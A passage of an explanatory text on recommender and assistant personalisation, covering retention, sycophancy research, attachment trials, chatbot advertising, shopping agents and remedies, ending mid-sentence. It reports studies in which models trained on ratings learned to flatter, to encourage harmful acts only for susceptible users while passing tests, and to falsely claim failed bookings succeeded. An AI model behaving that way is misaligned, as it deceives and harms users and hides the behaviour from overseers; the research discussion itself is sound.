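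Two hypothetical streaming services each keep 95% of their subscribers from month to month. All of the first service's subscribers think about their subscription every month, and 5% decide to leave. Only one in ten of the second service's subscribers thinks about it in a given month, but half of those cancel, so it also loses 5%. The retention rates are the same even though customers who consider whether to stay are much more likely to keep the first service than the second.

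*Trust, Commitment, and Loyalty* separates affective commitment, where customers stay because they want to, from calculative commitment, where they stay because leaving is expensive or the alternatives are poor. Repeat buying without a favourable attitude is called spurious loyalty. In a simulation in the chapter that assumes a correlation of 0.45 between attitudes and repeat buying, 36% of repeat buyers have a below-average attitude to the brand. This isn't an estimate for any real company, but it shows how many unenthusiastic customers a good retention rate could include.

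Gyms provide some of the best-known evidence from real subscriptions. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier examined the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members on a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Monthly members took an average of 2.3 months to cancel after their last visit, which cost them $187, and the gym would have counted them as retained customers during that time.

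Monthly members could leave at any time, but they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a full year. The monthly contract renewed automatically, whereas the annual one ended unless the member renewed it. Members chose their own contracts, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, satisfaction alone does not easily explain the low attendance and the delays in cancelling.

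*Selling Subscriptions*, by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, studies what happens when subscribers have to decide whether to continue. When a bank replaces a payment card, a subscription on the old card can lapse unless the customer enters the new details. In data on ten popular services, many more subscriptions ended in the months when cards changed. The paper estimates that inattention raised revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what fully attentive customers would have paid. Some people may have let a subscription lapse because updating a card is a nuisance, so not every lapse means the subscription was unwanted. Because the effect of inattention varies so much, retention is a much better sign of satisfaction for some services than for others.

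Some customers anticipate that they may fail to cancel a subscription they no longer want. In a field experiment at a European newspaper, Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain found that fewer readers accepted a trial subscription when it renewed automatically than when it ended by itself. A company that relies on inertia may therefore keep its existing customers longer but put off new ones.

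Habit can also keep people coming back to a service after they stop enjoying it, as it kept cinema-goers eating stale popcorn.

Personalisation also makes it harder to switch shops. After five years, the shop knows Ines's boot size, her budget and which tents she sent back. A rival would have to learn all this from scratch, so its first recommendations would be worse. She may stay because the shop serves her well, but she would also stay if its service got somewhat worse, as long as it remained better than a rival's. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (2025) describes this kind of imbalance, in which a company's AI can record, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship far better than the customer can. This gives the company power over her, even if it never uses that power. She may tell the company less, or come to depend on it. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't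 establish how many customers react in either way.

### When a long-term objective serves the customer

Suppose a streaming service is worth £15 a month to Ines after she has paid for it, and the best rival would be worth £8. Moving to the rival would cost her £30 worth of effort, and she thinks a year ahead. Spread over the year, the effort comes to £2.50 a month, so she stays as long as her present service is worth at least

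£8 − £2.50 = £5.50.

The company could add advertisements or raise its price until she gets £5.50 a month instead of £15, and she would still stay. If the company is sure of that, a system that maximises her lifetime value has a reason to go that far.

If leaving cost her nothing, the company would have to leave her with at least £8. If the rival also improved until it was worth £14 to her, the minimum would rise to £14. But these minimums constrain the company only if Ines notices when the service falls below them. If it gets worse so gradually that she still believes it is worth £15, or if she has forgotten that she pays for it, she won't leave.

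A long-term objective therefore serves customers best when they can leave easily, have good alternatives and know what they are getting. Google's users could switch to another search engine in seconds and could see how many ads were on the page. Even in these conditions, a company only has to keep its customers a little better off than they would be elsewhere. If it doesn't know exactly when each customer would leave, it has to treat them better than that to allow for error, but this margin shrinks as personalisation improves.

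People remain in a product market trap even when they are well informed and can leave easily. People who misjudge their own self-control can also keep returning to a service that leaves them worse off.

A company that maximises lifetime value does not want to keep every customer. Sheth and Shah describe calculating that value as a way to decide which customers to nurture and which to leave to competitors. A shop might value Ines because she buys expensive tents and treat a customer who returns half her orders as a loss. A gym that charges a flat monthly fee profits most from members who never come, and may lose money on someone who trains every day.

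## What changes when the system that personalises is a conversational assistant?

Suppose Ines asks a conversational assistant whether her summer tent will do for a winter trip. A shop's page can only present the tents that the shop sells. The assistant writes its answer on the spot, so it can change both which tent it recommends and how it describes it. Each message she types affects the next reply, and the service may keep notes from earlier conversations. If she has connected an account at a shop, the assistant may be able to place the order.

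### How the loop works in a conversation

In its first reply, the assistant warns Ines that snow could collapse the tent. When she answers that she has camped for years, it gives way and calls the tent a reasonable choice for someone with her experience. She presses the thumbs-up button.

Her protest changes the next reply because the model processes the whole conversation before each answer. If the service has a memory, it may also save a note that she is an experienced camper and insert it into later conversations. Neither step changes the model itself, but her thumbs-up can change the next version if the company trains on it, and that version will also answer other people's questions about tents.

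OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After general training on text, a model learns from examples of ideal responses. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses, and OpenAI chooses how much each one counts.

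Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, use a version of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it gives each response

advantage = (its reward − the average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose four replies to Ines are equally good, except that one flatters her. If a judge gives the flattering reply 7 points and the others 6, its advantage is 1.73. If the judge gives it only 6.1 points, its advantage is still 1.73, because the spread of the scores shrinks in proportion to its lead. When nothing else separates the replies, a slight preference for flattery therefore influences training as much as a strong one.

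### Training on approval

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with people or flatter them when it should correct them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how severe this could become when a model is trained on user ratings. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by software. Some of these users approved when the model encouraged them to do something harmful, and it learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to identify them from cues in their background, and it still gave everyone else appropriate advice.

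Invented approval rates show why such a small group can matter:

| Policy | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Approval from the other 98% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice for everyone | 40% | 60% | 59.6% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 90% | 20% | 21.4% |
| Encouragement for the susceptible only | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

The model gets the most approval by treating the two groups differently, but overall approval rises by just one percentage point, so a company that watched only that figure would see no reason to worry. Standard tests might not reveal the problem either, because with 2% of users susceptible, the retrained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The same incentive can lead a recommender to change its customers' tastes. As in the recommender simulations, the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited,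 and no real people took part.

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

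The new version did well in OpenAI's usual checks, and people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the checks before release tested for sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The update included several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the problem came from the ratings.

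Later research suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large datasets in which people compared responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but most often the two were equally agreeable. The preference was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the person was right.

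Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These models learned from published datasets rather than from users' thumbs-up ratings on a running service, so the results are compatible with OpenAI's account. But they suggest that a company could ignore its customers' ratings and still produce a sycophantic assistant.

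Companies also use language models as judges, and the instructions for a judge can introduce the same fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to have this effect. For "supportiveness", instructions written by a language model rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers trained some copies of a small model on instructions that favoured each value and others on instructions that favoured its opposite. After ten steps of training, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than the others, and after 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%). When the researchers picked 20 values at random, favouring some increased inappropriate agreement and favouring others reduced it, so the fault depends on which values a developer chooses and how the instructions define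 them.

### What a good rating measures

A thumbs-up records how someone felt about a reply, which can differ from how good the reply was. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 398 people to one of four versions of an assistant, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement. In a separate test that repeatedly challenged each version's answers, this one was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic.

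Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the two versions instructed to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one, so a company may gain little by adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant. The finished emails did not clearly differ in quality, but each version had only about 50 users in each study, too few to rule out a modest difference.

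Evidence from real conversations is consistent with this. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

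Some users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If one of them had pressed thumbs-up on first reading the draft, the training data would record a success, just as the shop's log did when Ines bought the headlamp. But the comparison covers only people who chose to leave a rating, and some of them may have sincerely wanted to hand over the decision.

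Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measures sycophancy directly, in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when people pushed back, as Ines did about her tent, and 9% when they didn't.

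A newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor in a test that made it continue conversations where earlier versions had been sycophantic. A version of Claude graded the responses, and Anthropic checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

### Four weeks with a friendlier model

An assistant can also appeal to people by behaving like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this over time in a randomised trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in gambling or drug addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

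The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour: humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. By adding or subtracting this pattern, they made five versions of the model, from cold and formal (−1) to very warm (+1). They randomly assigned each participant a version, a topic (their emotional life or British politics), and a model with or without notes from their earlier conversations. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

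The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Difference (warm minus cold) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No clear difference |
| Feeling understood, whole month | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
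| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19 as people grew to like them. The gap therefore narrowed by about 0.36 points per session, or nearly seven points over the 19 sessions after the first. A company that compared the two after one session would have greatly overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth.

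Sadness at the end of the week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by about two points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Most of this rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so sadness might have risen more slowly in a longer trial. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed.

The warm versions lifted people's mood slightly after each conversation, but this effect faded too, and they didn't measurably improve psychosocial health. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small effect over a month. Social health, which covers loneliness and contact with other people, didn't clearly change either.

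The researchers also classified participants by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. Only liking rose for 14%, and for 23% wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency. The 23% is a share of all participants, including those with cold models, and it counts even very small changes. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, a quarter of people would land in each group. Comparing the versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When warm models in emotional conversations were compared with cold models in political ones, there was one more for every 11.

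Engagement, attachment and demand for companionship all peaked at a warmth setting of +0.5, and people reacted less well to the warmest version. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28 and the trend was upwards, so commercial assistants were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment.

A separate group of 1,506 people had just one session and answered questions again a month later. Among them, warm models had no clear effect on later demand for companionship. Participants in both groups could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% of those who had a month of conversations did so. Their odds of doing so were twice those of the single-session group. But the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and people willing to talk to an AI every weekday may have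 been more prone to attachment from the start.

The same limit applies to whether a month with any of these models is better than a month without one. People who discussed politics ended with slightly better emotional health than the single-session group, but people who discussed their feelings did not. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time from something more useful, but this comparison is not randomised either.

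### What memory adds

In the trial, giving the model notes on earlier conversations made no clear difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it, or to their psychosocial health. Participants did notice the memory, rating how well the model seemed to remember earlier conversations at 84 out of 100 with the notes and 33 without. The notes also made the model seem a little more like a friend, by three points. Warmth made the model seem more personalised by 13 points even without notes, so a warm manner may create an impression of being known that memory adds little to. The notes covered at most four weeks, and years of shared history could matter more.

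Memory can have a larger effect on what the assistant says. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages in which invented people made claims that needed correcting, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the sender before the message. The sender's own profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. When that conversation came between the sender's own profile and the message, the rate was 2.4 points higher than with no added text.

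Even without a profile, the models also inappropriately agreed more often with people who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than with people who seemed open to it (14%). This form of personalisation is unfortunate because the people least likely to look for a second opinion got the fewest corrections.

The two results are consistent if memory changes the advice more than it changes how the customer feels about it. A note that Ines is an experienced camper might not make her fonder of the assistant, but it could make the assistant less likely to warn her about snow. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. The 14-model test used synthetic profiles and messages designed to invite agreement, so memory's effect may be smaller in real conversations.

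### A tool or a companion?

Marketing researchers distinguish exchange relationships, in which people expect something in return for what they give, from communal ones, in which they expect care. Most people in the British trial saw their model as more of a tool than a friend, which is closer to an exchange relationship. Warm versions moved this rating 14 points towards "friend", and the change appeared within a week. In the survey before the trial, a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so every week. Most of them had used general assistants like ChatGPT rather than products made for companionship, so a company can't assume that everyone who opens a general assistant wants a service.

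Byun (2025), in *We Are in An Exchange Relationship*, asked whether people respond well to an assistant's empathy for longer in an exchange relationship or a communal one. Over three months, 329 people used either an empathetic or a neutral assistant, some for work (the exchange relationship) and others for daily matters such as what to have for lunch (the communal one). Both groups responded well to empathy at first, and the paper reports that the response lasted longer at work. This evidence is only suggestive, because the paper gives no effect sizes and presents some of its results as expectations, and choosing lunch is a weak test of companionship.

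Since October 2025, OpenAI has tested its models for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. The test grades what a model writes but doesn't follow users for weeks, which is how Kirk and colleagues detected growing attachment.

### Advertising in the conversation

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. By August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

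According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a language model works out what the customer is looking for from several turns of the conversation, and the system runs an auction among advertisers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Magnite and PubMatic as ChatGPT Ad Buying Channels* reports that advertisers set spending limits, bid and upload their ads, but OpenAI decides which ads appear and where. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes a newer format that shows pictures of products while a customer waits for ChatGPT to generate an image, and announces more tools for measuring what ads achieve.

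When OpenAI announced plans in January 2026 to show ads in ChatGPT, it said they would help pay for a free version. It also said that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise for time spent in the product. Few recommender companies make commitments about their objectives so plainly, but outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps them.

It is less clear how the auction weighs an advertiser's bid against the customer's interests. Many online auctions rank ads by the bid multiplied by the chance of a click. Suppose a tent maker bids £2 to reach Ines, with a 3% chance of a click, and a firm that rents out winter tents bids 50p, with an 8% chance. The tent maker wins, by 6p to 4p, although renting might suit someone who camps in snow once a year. If ChatGPT's auction works like this, it matters more than it would on a shop's home page, because Ines may already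 have told the assistant her budget, her plans and her worries about the trip.

### Agents that buy

A personal agent can also act for the customer when she isn't there. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the customer connects. They compete with Muse, a personal agent from Meta.

Shopping agents weaken the evidence that feeds back into personalisation. When Ines picks a tent from a page, her choice reveals something about her tastes, but when an agent picks it for her, the order mostly reflects what the agent's model predicted about her. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that she wants the lightest tent available. The agent buys that tent without showing her any others, and she finds it adequate and keeps it. The log then contains a purchase that seems to support the wrong prediction.

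She would also find it hard to notice a small bias. Suppose one tent is worth £60 more to her than it costs and another is worth £55 more, but the agent's maker earns an £8 commission on the second. An agent that maximised only her benefit would buy the first, while one that maximised her benefit plus the commission would buy the second. She would still have a good tent, so she would have no reason to complain.

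A user's ratings can't correct what she doesn't see. In one simulation by Williams and colleagues, a booking assistant's booking tool failed. The simulated users couldn't see the tool and gave bad ratings when the model admitted the failure, so the model learned to report that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them.

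It is easier to find out what personal agents can do than what their makers train them to maximise. Ines would need to know whether sellers can pay to be chosen, and whether a completed order counts as a success in training even if she later returns the tent.

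## Which remedies work, and how well?

The shop's engineers could try to serve Ines better by improving what the system learns about her or by changing what it maximises. She could also try to steer the system herself, and a law could require the shop to help her. Some of these remedies are already used by services with hundreds of millions of customers, while others have been tested only on simulated people.

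Even a well-meant remedy needs to be tested against a comparison group. The celebrity videos that urged people to go to bed raised late-night use, and nobody could have known this if every viewer had received the same treatment.

### Finding what the log leaves out

Deliberate exploration is the most direct way to get the bread tin onto Ines's screen. The shop reserves a few places on each page for items whose appeal to her is uncertain, records what she does and retrains the system. Spotify's podcast recommender explores more when its estimates are less certain, which wastes fewer recommendations than choosing at random.

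The benefit of exploration is hard to measure. Suppose the shop explores with half its customers and discovers that a neglected bread tin sells well. If both halves share one model, the system will soon recommend the tin to the other half too. Comparing the halves would then capture the drawbacks of exploring, which affect only the first half, but miss most of the benefit. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024), Yi Su and colleagues at Google divided the catalogue as well as the users, so that each group could benefit only from its own discoveries. They found that exploration helped more items reach an audience.

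Exploration fails if customers don't notice the uncertain items, and too much of it makes the page worse. It may also change their tastes.

Engineers can also correct the log they already have. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, counts each response 1/p times, where p is the response's chance of being logged. Suppose a listener would give five stars to 20 songs and two stars to 80, an average of 2.6. If she rates half of the five-star songs and one in twenty of the others, the log contains ten fives and four twos, which average 4.1. Weighting counts each five twice and each two 20 times, so the ten fives represent 20 songs, the four twos represent 80, and the average is 2.6 again.

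In 2016, Tobias Schnabel and colleagues tested inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that were less likely to be recorded. They used data from Yahoo!'s music service, where some listeners had also rated songs picked at random. Weighting improved predictions for the random songs. But the researchers used a small sample of the random ratings to estimate how likely each rating was to be recorded, and ordinary logs don't contain random ratings.

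A wrong estimate of p brings some of the bias back. If engineers believe that the listener rates one in ten of the songs she doesn't love, their corrected average is 3.0. An item with a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing gets a weight of 1,000, so a single accidental click on it can distort the result. The method can't help with a bread tin that the shop never shows, because there are no responses to weight. It works best alongside exploration, since a shop that fills part of its page at random knows exactly how likely each item was to appear there.

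To learn whether its recommendations are changing people's tastes, a company needs the missing experiment described earlier, a long holdback test that measures taste separately, because neither method can show this. The test would only slightly reduce use of a large company's service. Suppose a service has ten million customers, and each one it holds back uses it 12% less, the estimated effect of giving Netflix customers a popularity list. Holding back 37,000 customers, enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference in tastes, would reduce total use by about 0.04%.

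The greater difficulty is keeping people in the test. Suppose each group starts with 1,000 customers, half of whom prefer the bread tin to the tent. If 200 of those who prefer the tin leave one group because its pages bore them, 300 of the remaining 800 customers prefer the tin. The share has dropped from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody's taste has changed. Researchers would have to survey the people who left as well.

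### Asking customers what they value

The most common remedy for a bad goal is to ask people about what they have seen and use their answers in the ranking. In 2021, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote that the service asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the viewing time as valued only if they give it four or five. Most people never get a survey, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have answered. It checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training data.

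Facebook was also expanding its use of direct feedback to learn which content people find most valuable, according to a product director quoted in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want* (Benton, 2021).

How much this changes depends on the weight that the company gives to the answers. Take the two useful videos about pitching a tent. Ines would watch the clear one for three minutes and the padded one for seven, and their value to her is 6 and 4. If the system ranks videos by

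minutes + w × predicted value,

the clear video scores 3 + 6w and the padded one 7 + 4w, so the clear one comes first only if w is more than 2. With a smaller weight, the company could truthfully say that it uses satisfaction surveys and still show her the padded video. Errors in prediction raise the bar. If the model overrates the padded video at 5.5, w has to be more than 8.

Surveys can fail in other ways too. People who answer may differ from people who don't, and an answer given straight after a video can't reflect regret felt the next morning. A system trained to get favourable survey answers may learn to please people at the moment they are surveyed, as with thumbs-up ratings for ChatGPT. A feed built from what people say they want may also shield them from disagreement, as it did in the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues.

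Some field tests change the ranking without asking the customer anything. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension reordered their feeds for ten days, using a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, in each case by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

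The effect is small, but it came from moving one kind of post up or down for ten days. The experiment also showed that outsiders can test a different ranking without the platform's help. It didn't measure whether people were better off overall, and a ten-day test can't show whether the effect lasts.

These alternatives don't have to reduce engagement much. Pinterest's penalty for abandoned pins and Facebook's demotion of borderline videos both raised it slightly. But companies are more likely to publish successful changes, so these results probably make the remedy look better for engagement than it is.

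### Predicting a preference shift before launch

A company could also check whether a new recommender is likely to change people's tastes before it releases it. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose a way to do this using the logs of earlier recommenders:

1. Collect sequences of what each person saw and what they chose. The researchers used 10,000 simulated sequences of ten steps each, from a mixture of recommenders.
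2. Train a model to estimate a person's tastes at the next step from everything so far. Nobody can observe tastes, so the model combines its estimate with an assumed rule for how people choose and predicts the next choice. Training improves the estimate until these predictions match the real choices.
3. Let the new recommender serve simulated customers. The model draws a customer's likely tastes, the recommender shows her a list, the model picks an item from it, and this choice becomes part of her history. After many repetitions, the company has a forecast of how tastes would develop.
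4. Compare the forecast with changes that seem safe. The researchers use two standards: the tastes people start with, and the tastes they would develop if they saw random recommendations.
5. Retrain the recommender with the comparison built into its objective.

The choice rule assumes that a person becomes exponentially more likely to choose an item as its value to her rises. To compare tastes in the fourth step, the researchers value the items she chose under the new recommender, first by her tastes at the time and then by the safe tastes. If Ines's choices are worth 7 by her new tastes and 2 by her earlier, safe tastes, the distance is 5.

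The new objective is

engagement + ν₁ × (value by starting tastes) + ν₂ × (value by natural tastes),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each standard counts. The researchers gave all three terms equal weight. The table compares systems that they trained by reinforcement learning, scored by the simulated people's true tastes:

| Value of people's choices | No penalty | With penalty | With penalty, trained on the learned model |
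|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
| By the tastes they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| By the tastes they would have developed naturally | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |

The third column matters most in practice, because a real company can't train on people's true tastes. Training on the logs worked nearly as well as training on true tastes.

The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. For many companies, a fairer comparison is with the recommender that looks only one step ahead, which scored 5.71. The penalised system scored about 8% less than that. The improvement in the other two rows is not very surprising, since the researchers trained the system to raise those scores.

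The forecasts overestimated the value of the system without a penalty. The learned model estimated the value of people's choices at 1.28 when judged by their starting tastes and 2.05 when judged by their natural tastes, but both true values were negative. A company relying on these forecasts would have thought the system mildly good for people, though it would still have ranked the penalised system higher. The method is therefore more useful for choosing between recommenders than for establishing that one is safe.

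This method faces further obstacles outside a simulation. If the assumed choice rule is wrong, the estimates of taste will be too, although poor predictions of people's choices would give some warning. The logs also need to come from varied recommenders, or the model has to extrapolate how people respond to pages unlike any they have seen. Finally, the penalty applies to welcome changes that aren't on its list of safe ones, so the system would lose points if a recommendation led Ines to take up cycling and she loved it.

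### Giving no credit for changing the customer

In 2022, Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which remove a system's incentive to change people but don't penalise change itself. Engineers draw a diagram of how the system's actions affect its reward. Showing Ines a tent can lead to a click directly, because she likes it, or indirectly, by making her keener on tents next month. The engineers exclude the path that runs through changes in her tastes, so the system gets credit only for reward from other paths.

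To calculate that credit, the system has to work out how many clicks a page would get if Ines's tastes developed as they would under some baseline. In the earlier example, a page of camping equipment beat a mixed page by 352 clicks to 260 over a year, because it turned her into a keen camper. If the mixed page is the baseline, a path-specific objective scores the camping page as though she had kept clicking on only four items a week. Its score is then 4 × 52 = 208, which is lower than the mixed page's 260.

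The system may still change her tastes by accident. Suppose a third page would get 5.1 clicks a week with her present tastes, but slowly puts her off baking. It scores 265, so the system picks it. Her loss of interest doesn't affect the score, which is based on her present tastes. A penalty for changing her tastes would cover accidental changes too, but it would also discourage harmless ones.

Both methods need a good model of how tastes respond to recommendations, and the experiments on real customers haven't yet produced one. A shop therefore can't be sure whether Ines would have become a keen camper without the recommendations.

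### Telling the system what to show

Customers can also directly correct what the system has inferred about them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, describes a feature that Facebook launched on 13 October 2026. Users can see the interests the system has inferred, add or remove topics, and type what they want into a chatbot prompt. If they mark a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about it. The company says recommendations update in real time, both in the main feed and in short videos.

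Older controls were less precise. According to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), those two buttons were originally called "Show more" and "Show less". The International Business Times quoted Facebook as saying that "Show less" lowered a post's ranking score only temporarily. Instagram lets people edit the topics behind their short videos, but they can't ask for fewer ads, according to Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*. So customers can adjust the system's estimate of what they like, but the company still decides what the system maximises.

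A reset goes further and clears what the system has learned. But if Ines resets the shop's video feed and then watches as she did before, a system with the same goal will probably learn the same things again. A reset is more useful when her habits have changed and the old data is slowing the system's adjustment to them.

The best evidence on whether such buttons work comes from *Does This Button Work?*, a 2022 study by the Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser through a subsidiary. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting YouTube videos. Behind the scenes, it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none at all for a control group. The researchers then counted how many similar videos YouTube went on to recommend:

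| Feedback sent | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend this channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Someone who pressed "Not interested" would still get 89 of every 100 unwanted videos. The control with the clearest meaning worked best, since a system can easily identify a video's channel but has to infer which features of the video the viewer disliked. Facebook's new controls may do better because follow-up questions in plain language could make these inferences more accurate, but the controls are too recent for much independent evidence.

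### When an instruction conflicts with a later click

Suppose Ines tells the video feed that she is no longer interested in tents, then watches a video about one a week later. She may have changed her mind, or she may have watched it only because she was tired. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, argues that this conflict between what users say and what they do is now the main question about user controls. Meta says it combines what users type on Facebook with its existing signals, so a person's behaviour can outweigh her instructions.

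For example, suppose her instruction takes four points off the score of every tent video, and this effect halves each week. A few tent videos still reach her, and she watches three a week, each of which adds a quarter of a point. After one week, tent videos score 1.25 points less than before she complained. After two weeks, they score 0.5 points more, although she never withdrew the instruction.

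Trattner proposes that a request to pause or remove a topic should last for a stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. A request to see less of a topic could keep adapting to the user's behaviour, as long as the company makes this clear. Some controls already have a fixed term. Instructions to the Threads feed last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. A three-day term suits a temporary interest, such as following a football tournament, better than a lasting aim, such as giving up gambling videos.

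An instruction isn't always better evidence than a click. Ines might reject tents in a bad mood after a wet weekend, or the system might apply her instruction too broadly and remove everything to do with the outdoors. But a mistaken instruction is easy to fix if she can see it in her settings, whereas she may never find out that a few late-night views have overridden it. It therefore makes sense for the instruction to take precedence by default. If her behaviour keeps contradicting it, the system can ask whether she still means it.

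### Steering by what one clicks

People also try to train their feeds by choosing what to click on. Three theoretical papers ask how well this can work.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, study someone who limits what she consumes so that it doesn't change her. Her opinion on an issue runs from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each time she reads a recommended article, her new opinion is

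α × (original opinion) + β × (latest opinion) + (1 − α − β) × (the article's position).

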